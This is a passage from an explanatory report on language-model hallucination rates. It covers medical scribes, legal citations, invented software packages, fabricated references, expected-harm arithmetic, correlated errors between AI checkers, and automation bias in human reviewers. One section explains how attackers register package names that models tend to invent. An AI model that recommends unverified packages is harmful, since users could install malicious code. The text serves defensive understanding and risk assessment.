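Data from the scribe's vendor showed that doctors left 143 of 960 notes (14.9%) unedited. We can't multiply 5.3% by 14.9% to conclude that 0.8% of notes went into patients' records with a serious error. Doctors may leave a note alone because it is correct, and they may fix the wording of another while missing a false dose.

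The main uncertainty in the Epic tool's rate comes from the automated detector. Bodanki and colleagues compared its labels with doctors' labels on 295 units from five summaries, and the labels differed on nine, or about 3%. If they differ equally often elsewhere, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 15%, a much wider range than the sampling interval in the table. Five summaries are a small basis for that assumption.

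The "twelve percent of time" in Yesil Science's headline could also mislead readers, because the figure is a share of the units within summaries, not of the summaries themselves. Each summary had about 60 units, so the detector flagged seven per summary on average. When Bodanki and colleagues had the tool summarize the same record again, the new version had the same meaning in only 37.9% of cases. A doctor who finds no errors in one summary has therefore learned little about the next one, even for the same patient.

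### Why the medical rates do not convert into each other

Notes in the study by Asgari and colleagues had about 29 sentences on average. If a note has 30 sentences and each has an independent 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, the chance of at least one is

$$1-(1-0.0147)^{30} \approx 0.36.$$

This is close to the 31.3% of notes in which Fox and colleagues found an error, but only by coincidence.

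Hallucinations are probably not independent. A scribe that gets a drug's name wrong may repeat the mistake throughout a note, and some set-ups hallucinated much more often than others. The 191 hallucinated sentences could have completely filled about seven notes or appeared one each in 191 notes, so the share of notes with a hallucination could be anywhere from under 2% to 42%.

The two studies also counted different errors. Asgari and colleagues found 1,712 omissions, or 3.8 per note. If these fell at random, about 98% of notes would have at least one. Counting only major errors, whether hallucinations or omissions, would give about 56%. So the same labelled notes can give 36%, 56% or 98%, depending on which errors the tester counts.

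The gap between the figures does not narrow when the comparison is limited to the same collection of transcripts. Asgari and colleagues took their transcripts from PriMock57, a public collection of mock British consultations. Counting only notes from that collection, Fox and colleagues found errors in 43.4%. The studies still differ in other ways. Asgari and colleagues tested GPT-4 and used human reviewers, while Fox and colleagues tested commercial products from 2026 and used AI models instructed to reject doubtful findings.

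Rates can still be hard to compare when studies use the same definitions. Nakano and Imura (2026), in *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, applied the error categories of Asgari and colleagues at a hospital in Kyoto. They found errors in 9 of 11 summaries (82%, with an interval from about 52% to 95%) and counted 19 hallucinations, or 1.7 per summary, compared with 0.4 per note in the earlier study. But the Kyoto tool condensed a patient's hospital record, while the earlier study's notes each covered one conversation, and 11 summaries are too few for a precise rate.

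Reports from users are even harder to convert into rates. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a trial in outpatient clinics, 47% of surveyed staff reported hallucinations. This is the share who had seen at least one, so it will tend to rise the longer they use the product, even if the product stays the same.

Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, collected voluntary written comments on 467 of 50,123 consultations (0.93%) at an American hospital system. However, 415 of the 470 doctors sent no comments, while one sent 151. Some comments were about formatting, and doctors may correct an error without reporting it. Dai and colleagues rightly treat the comments as evidence of which problems exist, not how common they are. Mistakes in the names, doses and instructions for medicines were among the most frequent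 complaints.

Comparisons within a study are safer, because the same judges apply the same rules to both sides. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study that found hallucinations in 31% of the vendor's AI notes and in 20% of notes that doctors wrote for the same visits. The 20% suggests that the reviewers were strict or that doctors also write things that nobody said. The gap of 11 percentage points is more informative than the 31% alone. *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a pilot on 100 hospital admissions. Junior doctors changed less of the AI-written summaries than of those written by physicians, but senior doctors found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts, so the amount of editing is a poor measure of accuracy.

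### Hallucinations in court filings

The best-known figures from law are counts with no denominator, so they don't give a rate. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains a public database of court decisions in cases where someone relied on AI-invented material, usually citations. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) recorded 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported 2,334 by 23 November 2026.

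Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes a false citation only if a court notices it and mentions it in a decision that Charlotin then finds. Charlotin explains that the database does not cover all fake citations or all uses of AI in court filings. It also includes a few cases in which someone alleged the use of AI but nobody confirmed it.

Nobody knows how many filings people write with AI, so the count cannot be converted into a rate. In a quarter with 400 cases, the rate would be 0.04% if there were a million such filings and 2% if there were 20,000. AI use is clearly widespread among young lawyers. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. But most cases in the database involve people representing themselves, whom surveys of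 law firms do not cover.

The database is also a poor basis for comparing countries. Vaquill AI (2026), a legal software vendor, found that 1,492 of the 2,184 cases listed in October came from the United States. Charlotin told Robert that his American coverage is particularly strong because court information is more accessible there. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reports that a separate British list reached 100 cases in October, but that list includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

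The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, and he does not think there are many cases, all things considered.

Part of the fall may disappear as he finds more cases. The quarterly figures total 1,390, of which 944 are from before 2026. The database had only 690 cases in mid-December 2025, so he has since added about 250 from before 2026, some of which courts may have decided in the last two weeks of December. The counts for recent quarters will probably grow in the same way.

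The errors may also be becoming harder to detect. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, quotes the Fifth Circuit, a US appeals court, as saying in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of the law. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* explains that a simple database lookup can show that a case does not exist or that its name and reference do not match, but someone has to read the opinion to detect a wrong page number, an altered quotation or a real case that does not support the argument. If models now invent fewer cases but still misdescribe real ones, the count could fall faster than the number of hallucinations.

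Not every false citation comes from AI, and an inaccurate citation alone does not show who or what produced it. *Organization’s audit of Federal Court decisions finds dozens of inaccurate citations* (Mach, 2026) reports errors in the decisions of a Canadian court, whose chief justice promised a review.

### Tests of legal research tools

Calculating a hallucination rate requires knowing how many questions were asked, which a controlled test can provide. In the 2024 study described earlier, Magesh and colleagues tested legal research tools on about 200 queries and judged the answers by hand. The tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of queries, depending on the tool, with a margin of error for each of roughly five to seven percentage points either way.

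These figures describe products from 2024, but people still quote them as if they were current. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), for example, uses the present tense for them. Legal software companies have had two years to adopt newer models and better search, so a law firm can't use the study to estimate how often this year's version will fail. The study does show that access to real documents did not prevent hallucinations in 2024, when some vendors suggested that it did. Even then, the rate on lawyers' ordinary questions may have been different, because some of the study's questions were traps, like the one about the judge who never existed.

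Newer tests give AI agents whole pieces of legal work. Artificial Analysis's version of the Harvey benchmark, which gives no credit for work with a material hallucination, measures how often an agent's work is good enough to use. Its scores give only an upper limit on the hallucination rate, because an agent can also lose credit by overlooking a clause or ignoring an instruction. If an agent earned credit on 70% of tasks, the judge found a material hallucination in at most 30% of them. This rate is per task, so it could be far higher than the per-question rates of the 2024 tools even if the agent were more accurate.

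### Invented software packages

Programmers rely on packages, ready-made code downloaded from public registries. A model that writes code sometimes recommends a package that does not exist. Usually the installation fails, but an attacker who learns which names models tend to invent can register one and upload malicious code under it. The next person who follows the model's advice will then install that code.

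For *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code and checked the package names against the registries. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for openly available models. The models invented more than 205,000 different names. The sample is so large that chance adds little uncertainty to these rates, which depend much more on the choice of models and programming tasks.

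These rates are per package named, so the rate per program could be higher. Looking up a package name to check that it exists takes little effort and is far more reliable than using an AI model to assess a medical note. But a lookup cannot detect a real package that does the wrong job, or an invented name that an attacker has already registered.

Spracklen and colleagues took prompts that had produced an invented package name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back every time in 43% of cases and never in 39%. Asking again would therefore expose some errors but repeat many others. The repeated names are also the most useful to an attacker, who can find them by asking the same model common programming questions.

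The study tested models from 2023 and 2024, so its percentages are out of date. Many current coding agents can look up a package or try to install it, which shows whether it exists. These checks protect users from harmless mistakes better than from attacks, because a malicious package published under an invented name will install without an error.

### Fabricated references in research papers

Researchers have also used lookups to check whether the references in published scientific papers exist. The Decoder reports on an audit of about 2.5 million biomedical papers, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, who also led the test of 26 models discussed earlier. The rate of invented references in these papers has risen more than twelvefold since 2023, and the team considers language models a likely cause. The invented references often appeared in review articles, which doctors use to write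 treatment guidelines.

Nature reports that publishers are also seeing more fabricated references in the manuscripts they receive. Before chatbots, most citation errors were misspelled names, wrong dates and misreadings of real papers. In a similar study of non-existent citations, quoted by Mind Matters, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn that hallucinations are "steadily infiltrating knowledge production at scale".

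A twelvefold rise in published papers does not mean that models have become twelve times worse. The rate of invented references in print is roughly

$$\text{share of references from AI} \times \text{fabrication rate} \times \text{share that nobody catches}.$$

If the share of references that authors take from AI rose from 1% to 30% while the models' fabrication rate fell by half, invented references would become 15 times as common, assuming authors and editors caught the same proportion as before. The number of court cases depends on similar factors and on whether a judge notices the fabrication.

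The audit cannot be compared directly with tests of models, because the published literature includes many papers whose authors used no AI and many whose authors checked every reference. A test predicts what a researcher will get from a model on similar requests, while the audit measures how much false material reaches readers.

A search for references that do not exist also misses those that name a real paper but give wrong details, so it understates the problem for readers who care about such errors. Most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's references in Topaz's test had errors of this kind.

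### What drives the differences

One cause is how rare the necessary facts are in the training data. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers a tool that advised clinicians in African primary care. Evaluators found fabricated or clinically inaccurate content in 50 of its 1,469 responses, or 3.4%, with an interval of 2.5–4.5%. In 14 of the 50, the model misidentified a drug or misread an abbreviation. It took "FGC" to mean "female genital circumcision", when the clinician meant "fair general condition". It also flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although this is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. Such facts are probably scarce in the training data, although local clinicians use them every day. The full author lists of individual papers are also scarce, which may be why models so often invent co-authors. Tests of obscure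 knowledge, such as AA-Omniscience, therefore tend to give much higher hallucination rates than everyday work would.

Supplying a source can reduce hallucinations if the source contains the answer. In *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, models interpreted medical scans with and without information about the patient. Hallucinations occurred in 1,026 of 1,260 assessments without the information (81%) and in 849 of 1,260 with it (67%). These rates are far higher than those for scribes, partly because the models had to find the facts in an image, while scribes usually work from words.

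Search tools can almost eliminate fabricated references by giving every document an identifier and taking the reference from the database instead of letting the model write it. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025) cites a 2023 thesis which found that academic search tools such as Elicit and Scopus AI did not fabricate references. The model may still misdescribe a document's contents, as the legal research tools did.

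A source can also be incomplete, or the tool may not read all of it. When a patient's name was inaudible, one scribe in the study by Fox and colleagues called the patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. The Epic tool had access to whole hospital records but used an average of only 5.8% of each patient's notes.

How developers set up the task can matter as much as which model they choose. In tests by Asgari and colleagues, one set-up produced nine hallucinations in 25 notes, while a version that first extracted a list of facts produced 54 with the same model. Dividing a task can also help. For advice on treating strokes, *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* found an average hallucination rate of 20.6% when several AI agents shared the work, compared with 33.6% for a single model. Developers have to test each design, because a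 plausible improvement may increase hallucinations.

False information in the prompt is especially harmful. Respan, a software vendor, describes a study that gave six models medical cases containing a planted false detail. The models accepted or elaborated on the detail 65.9% of the time by default and 44.2% of the time after a one-line warning in the prompt. In a follow-up, GPT-5 did worse than the older GPT-4o, 65% compared with 53%. These rates apply only to cases with a planted error.

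Hallucination rates can differ even between two tasks in the same document. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a model that several hospitals in Taiwan used to help nurses write handover notes. During testing, the model sometimes produced an average body temperature that was not in the patient's record. The developers tightened the prompt and required nurses to check every note, but considered the remaining risk unacceptable for vital signs. They now display those numbers directly from the record and use the model only for narrative text, such as findings from radiology reports, where it seemed more reliable.

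## From a hallucination rate to expected harm

Expected harm is the chance that someone acts on an unnoticed hallucination, times the harm that follows. Many hallucinations are trivial, so a deployer can estimate that chance better by splitting it into four probabilities:

$$\text{expected harm} = P(H)\cdot P(C\mid H)\cdot P(M\mid H,C)\cdot P(A\mid H,C,M)\cdot L.$$

Here $H$ means that the response contains a hallucination, $C$ that the hallucination is consequential (it could change a decision), $M$ that review misses it, and $A$ that someone acts on it. $L$ is the average loss when someone acts on the hallucination.

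Suppose staff use an assistant 100,000 times and 2% of its responses, or 2,000, contain a hallucination. If one in seven of these is consequential, about 286 remain, and if reviewers miss 30% of those, about 86 reach someone who might act on them. If people act on half of the 86 and lose an average of $10,000 each time, the expected harm is about $430,000, or $4.30 per use.

Each probability applies only to the cases that remain after the previous step, so a reviewer's overall success rate can mislead. Reviewers who catch 1,400 of the 2,000 hallucinations miss 30% overall. But if they catch 1,300 of the trivial ones and only 100 of the 286 consequential ones, 186 consequential errors get through, instead of the 86 expected from a 30% miss rate.

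The average loss needs similar care. An average of $10,000 over 43 errors could come from 42 that cost $500 each and one that costs $409,000. A pilot of a few thousand uses would probably not include the expensive one.

### Which hallucinations matter

The "one in seven" comes from *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, in which Allaf and Ozcan (2026) put 100 orthodontics questions to five models, once each and without search tools. Forty-five questions contained something invented, such as a nonexistent treatment protocol or bracket system. The invention was the subject of the question in 20 of these and a passing detail in the other 25.

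Allaf and Ozcan sorted the hallucinations by what could happen if a clinician believed them. Their clinical tier covers errors that could change treatment, such as a made-up protocol or a wrong number. A made-up appliance falls in the operational tier, because looking for it wastes time or money. The epistemic tier covers citations that nobody can trace and findings credited to the wrong source, which make advice harder to check. One response can fall in several tiers.

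Of the 500 responses, 449 (89.8%) contained at least one hallucination, but only 65 (13.0%, interval 10.3–16.2%) had one in the clinical tier. By another count, 98 responses (19.6%) were in the operational tier and 420 (84.0%) in the epistemic tier. The 449 include 78 responses whose only fault was a citation the checking software failed to look up. If those 78 are not counted as containing hallucinations, the rate is 74.2%.

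| Model | Any hallucination | Excluding failed lookups | Clinical tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 50% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 64% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95% | 79% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 78% | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 16% |

The best and worst models differed by 27 percentage points overall but by only six at the clinical tier, where chance could explain the difference between any two models. Citations accounted for most of the 27-point gap. Llama 3.3 gave an average of 10.8 citations per response, and the software could find no record of 48.9% of them. Claude Opus 4.5 gave 3.0 per response, with no record of 15.8%. A buyer who chose a model by its overall rate would mainly be selecting for fewer, more accurate citations.

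This doesn't show that the models are equally safe, because with 100 questions the study had only a 56% chance of detecting a six-point difference. The relative gap didn't shrink, since Llama's rate was 1.4 times Claude's overall and 1.6 times at the clinical tier. Allaf and Ozcan conclude that the two measures rank the models differently, but only DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o change places.

Allaf and Ozcan devised the severity scale themselves and applied it to categories of error. No outside clinician rated the individual responses, whereas doctors rated their own notes in the pilot that Taylor describes. Allaf and Ozcan tried six ways of drawing the clinical boundary, and the share of responses inside it ranged from 11.4% to 43.6%. In the example above, that choice alone could change the number of dangerous errors from 86 to anywhere between 76 and 291. Asgari and colleagues classed 44% of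 the hallucinations in their clinical notes as major, which would give 264 dangerous errors in the example.

The benchmark is also a stress test. Clinical-tier errors occurred in 60 of 225 responses to questions with an invented element (26.7%), but in only 5 of 275 responses to questions without one (1.8%). If 2% of real questions contained a false premise, the combined rate would be about 2.3% instead of 13.0%. The 2.3% figure may be too low, because the coding rules allowed the "fabricated protocol" label only on questions with an invented element.

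A deployer can't always add severity ratings later. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, the study of African primary care, re-examined evaluators' comments on 50 hallucinated responses. For 20 of the responses, the comments did not explain the fault well enough to classify it. When reviewers first label an error, they should therefore also record what could have happened to the patient.

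### Why a second model is not an independent check

A hospital might try to reduce $P(M)$ by having a second model check the first. This helps less if the two models fail on the same questions. Allaf and Ozcan measured this overlap with the intra-class correlation, which is near 0 if answers to the same question are no more alike than answers to different questions, and near 1 if all the models fail or succeed together. The correlation was 0.07 for hallucinations of any kind and 0.83 for the clinical tier. Models gave untraceable citations on almost every topic, but their dangerous errors occurred on the same few questions.

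The coding rules produce much of the 0.83. Fabricated protocols account for 57 of the 65 clinical-tier responses. A response got that label if the question contained the right type of invention and the answer had at least 500 characters and none of the listed hedging phrases. Invented people and trials did not qualify, so one group of questions had no clinical-tier responses out of 40, while another had 28. On most questions, the five models therefore agreed only because none of their responses could receive the label.

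If hedging is ignored, 65 responses met the conditions for a fabricated protocol, which is about the number of responses five models would give to 13 questions. Of those 65 responses, 57 contained no hedging. A clinician who asked another of these models about the same protocol would seldom have received a warning.

Better evidence comes from tests in which every item gives every model a chance to fail. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Kohli converts the average correlation between models' errors, $\bar\phi = 0.391$, into an effective number of independent votes:

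$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} \approx 2.2.$$

Even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

Suppose two models each hallucinate on 2% of questions. If their errors were independent, the second would fail on 2% of the questions the first got wrong. With a correlation of 0.39, it would fail on about 40% of them. The figure for factual questions could be lower, because people often disagree about the sentence pairs Kohli used. Two models may also give different wrong answers, and their disagreement would alert a reader.

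Choosing better models or a different kind of checker may not prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were substantially more correlated between models that were individually accurate, and between models from the same developer. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialized grading model.

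### Rare events and false alarms

Systems that search for rare events have the same problem as a judge that looks for rare hallucinations: most of what they report can be false. Kucharski, in *Small hallucinations, big problems*, imagines AI agents that read each day's news for a kind of crisis that occurs on one day in 1,000. He assumes they are wrong 1% of the time, whether by missing a real event or by inventing one. If $E$ is the event and $F$ is a report of it, Bayes' theorem gives

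$$P(E\mid F)=\frac{0.001\times 0.99}{0.001\times 0.99+0.999\times 0.01}\approx 0.09.$$

Over 100,000 days, the agents correctly report 99 of the 100 real events and invent 999 more. They make about ten false reports for every true one, even though they are right on 99% of days.

Checking a false alarm may only require reading the source. But an organization that tracks 1,000 such events would have to investigate about ten false alarms a day to find one real event. Kucharski points out that this work quickly reduces the time the agents save.

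Medical laboratories often handle this problem by running another test on positive samples. A second model with the same accuracy, whose errors were independent of the first's, would reverse the ratio here, leaving about ten true reports for each false one. If the second model instead repeated 40% of the first's false alarms, about four false reports would still remain for each true one.

### Repeated use and long tasks

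As with the sentences in a clinical note, the probability of at least one error in $n$ independent uses, each with error probability $p$, is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

In the example at the start of this section, 86 of every 100,000 uses led to a consequential error that review missed. A doctor who used the assistant 20 times a day for 250 days would average 4.3 such errors in the year, with about a 99% chance of at least one.

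The average number of errors, $np$, is correct whether or not the errors are independent, but the formula for the probability of at least one error, $1-(1-p)^n$, requires independence. When errors are concentrated among some users, assuming independence overstates how many people are affected and understates how badly each of them is affected. Suppose one user in ten works on a subject where the system fails 10% of the time, and it never fails for anyone else. The overall rate is 1%, so the formula predicts that 63% of users will have encountered an error after 100 uses each. Only about 10% will have, but they will have encountered about ten each.

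The formula matters more for agents, which work through a task in many steps. At a 1% error rate per step, a 50-step task has about a 40% chance of at least one error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes this repeated exposure from contamination, in which the agent keeps a false result and reuses it, and from a cascade, in which one error influences several later steps. An agent that misreads the date on a contract, for example, might miscalculate every deadline that follows from it. Contamination and cascades do not change the probability of a first error, so the formula may still estimate that correctly, but they make the damage larger than a count of independent errors would suggest.

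The formula understates the probability of an error if a developer measures $p$ on short tasks and later steps are harder. If the error rate rose to 3% for the last 25 of the 50 steps, the chance of at least one error would be 64%. The formula overstates the probability of a bad result if the agent corrects itself, for example after a software test fails. At the original error rate, an agent that repaired half its errors would finish with an uncorrected one about 22% of the time. But repair may come too late if the agent has already sent an email or placed an order.

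People can limit the accumulation of errors by intervening early. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a survey of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before human intervention. If each step has a 1% chance of an error, ten steps have about a 10% chance of at least one.

### How often human review fails

Human reviewers miss some errors, and researchers can measure how often only if they know which outputs were wrong. The share of notes that doctors leave unedited doesn't measure this. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* gives a small direct measurement. An AI draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who worked from the draft removed the false details, and the least experienced left them in. The miss rate was therefore 17%, but with so few doctors the true rate could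 be anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

The way a system presents its advice may strongly affect how often users repeat its errors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation repeated its error in 25–31% of assessments, and those who saw step-by-step reasoning did so in 30%. Among those who saw a ranked list of five diagnoses, 63–80% of answers matched the wrong diagnosis at the top. Replacing the 30% in the earlier example with that range would raise the number of missed errors from 86 to between 181 and 229.

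Those percentages come from only four to seven wrong cases per format, and the cases differed between formats, which may explain some of the difference. The advice also helped overall. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone. Yet GPT-4 by itself was more accurate than every group, partly because radiologists sometimes rejected correct advice.

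A doctor who gives the same wrong diagnosis as a model might have made that mistake anyway. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors conducted 260 consultations with simulated patients. The software produced suggestions in every consultation but hid them in about half. When its leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of cases if the doctor could see it and 38.8% if not. Seeing the suggestion therefore added about 17 percentage points, though that difference could be due to chance. The AI also increased the share of consultations in which the doctor listed the correct diagnosis, from 62.3% to 74.6%. One author works for the company that makes the software, and the cases were deliberately difficult.

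The formula for expected harm counts all errors that people act on, including those they would have made without the AI. To decide whether the AI makes things worse, a deployer has to subtract the harm from unaided work. The 38.8% also shows why a doctor is an imperfect check on a model, since the doctors often made the same mistake as the software without seeing its answer. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a second reader improves safety only if the two readers do not fail on the same cases for the same reasons.

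Training does not remove the problem. In the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI each diagnosed six written cases. Half could consult ChatGPT advice with serious errors planted in three of the cases, and the rest could consult unaltered advice. The planted errors lowered the first group's diagnostic scores by an average of 14.0 percentage points (interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole loss fell on the three altered cases, it averaged about 28 points per case. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the doctors chose to consult ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

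Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, as a generally reliable product might.

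Warnings may recover some of the loss. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with 72 doctors, again planted errors in three of six cases. Doctors who saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the advice alone. The ratings came from three other models, which may detect planted errors more easily than natural ones because models tend to share natural errors. The benefit could therefore be smaller in practice.

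Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to how well they check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent on programming tasks and were often highly confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it. In interviews for *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting*, one doctor assumed that the scribe's notes were accurate even for consultations in languages the doctor did not speak, where the doctor could not have found an error.

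The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that over-reliance on automated advice appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. A miss rate measured in radiology is therefore a weak basis for predicting what a law firm's reviewers will overlook. The firm could get a better estimate by planting known errors in a sample of drafts, recording which ones its reviewers catch and removing any they miss before anyone uses the drafts.

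The miss rate may also change when the model improves. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a reviewer who weighs the time spent checking against the cost of a missed error. Let $\kappa$ be the average number of minutes needed to find an error that is present, $c$ the cost of missing it and $R$ the cost of repairing it, all in minutes. The reviewer does best to keep checking until the share of drafts with an undetected error falls to

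$$q^\dagger=\frac{\kappa}{c-R}.$$

With $\kappa=5$, $c=600$ and $R=10$, about 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. If 10% of drafts contain an error, the reviewer spends about 12 minutes on each draft and misses 8.5% of the errors. If a better model lowers the error rate to 2%, the reviewer spends about four minutes and misses 42%. The better model therefore saves reviewing time but doesn't reduce the harm. A deployer who assumed a fixed miss rate would wrongly expect the harm to fall by four-fifths.

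That calculation assumes the reviewer knows the true error rate. Lijo also tested an AI reviewer on short financial briefs with nine figures each. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The experiment involved no people, so the size of the effect in a hospital or law firm is unknown. An organization that measures its reviewers with planted errors should repeat the test after each upgrade, when staff may have started to check less.

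## Whether the hallucination rate can be driven to zero

Inattentive reviewers would matter much less if a model never hallucinated. Several mathematical results that seem to rule this out prove less than their titles suggest. Most concern base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't yet been trained as assistants, and a finished product can do things that a base model can't.

### Facts that appear only once

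*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) studies a base model under ideal conditions. Every statement in the training text is true, the documents are independent draws from one unchanging source, and no prompt is misleading. The paper considers only arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which nobody can work out from other facts. Sums are not arbitrary in this sense, because a model can learn the rules of arithmetic and apply them to new numbers.

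The argument uses the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. It estimates the missing mass, which is the probability that the next item from a source is not in the sample. Suppose the training text has 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthdays are stated only once. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 do not include that person's birthday. The next statement from the same source should therefore have about a 20% chance of giving a birthday that is not in the training text, so the missing mass is about 20%.

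Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if the statements to which it gives similar probability occur in real text, on average, about as often as the model generates them. This sense of calibration is unrelated to the calibration sets described earlier. About 20% of the birthdays in real text are new to the model, so at least about 20% of the birthdays a calibrated model generates must also be new. Nearly all of these will be false, because the model has no information about which dates are right and each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one.

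The 20% is a share of statements, not of people. If 800 of the 1,000 statements gave Einstein's birthday and the other 200 each gave a different person's, the share about people mentioned only once would still be 20%, although 200 of the 201 people are mentioned only once. The bound therefore applies when users ask about each person in proportion to how often that person appears in the training text. A genealogy service, whose customers mostly ask about obscure people, could expect a higher hallucination rate from the same model.

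### From generating statements to judging them

Kalai and colleagues extended this result in 2025 by relating it to an apparently easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. They imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training source and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any base model can serve as the judge. It accepts a statement if the probability of generating it is above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of plausible errors. They prove that

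$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model generates an error, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of the "is it valid?" test that the judge gets wrong, and $|V|$ is the number of plausible valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the difference between how often statements above the threshold occur in the model's output and in real text.

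The judge can make two kinds of error. It accepts a false statement only if the model gives that statement a probability above $1/|E|$, so if it accepts many false statements, the model also generates many. It rejects a true statement when the model gives that statement too little probability. A calibrated model gives the statements below the threshold the same total probability as real text does, so the missing probability must go to other statements below the threshold. True statements can receive at most $|V|/|E|$ of it, because there are at most $|V|$ of them and each gets at most $1/|E|$. The rest goes to false statements. The factor of two appears because true and false statements each make up half of the test.

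In the birthday example, suppose 20% of true statements concern people absent from the training text, and the judge accepts every birthday it has seen and rejects all others. It then wrongly rejects 20% of the true statements, which make up half the test, so it misjudges 10% of the whole test. Doubling this gives 20%, and subtracting 1/364 leaves about 19.7% as the lowest possible error rate for a perfectly calibrated model.

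Pretraining, the stage that produces a base model, tends to make $\delta$ small. It adjusts the model to reduce a loss that is larger when the model assigns real text a lower probability. If $\delta$ were large, scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down would reduce the loss further, so training would not yet have reached a minimum.

Kalai and colleagues also prove a version for arbitrary facts that allows for prompts and for "I don't know" as a response. If each question has $|E|$ possible wrong answers and the model learns from $N$ examples, then with at least 99% probability

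$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta,$$

where $\text{sr}$, the singleton rate, is the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. The corrections can be large. With a singleton rate of 20%, no miscalibration and a million examples about birthdays, the bound is only about 8%. With 100 million examples, it is about 18%. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is at most slightly above the singleton rate, so nobody can prove a much higher bound for calibrated models in general.

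Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that adding "I don't know" to the training text does not eliminate hallucination. A calibrated base model imitates how often writers abstained, but those writers abstained when they lacked a fact themselves, regardless of whether the model has learned it.

The inequality also covers errors that a better model could avoid. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered two or three. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. But reasoning cannot recover a stranger's birthday that was never in the training text.

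### Experiments on the bounds

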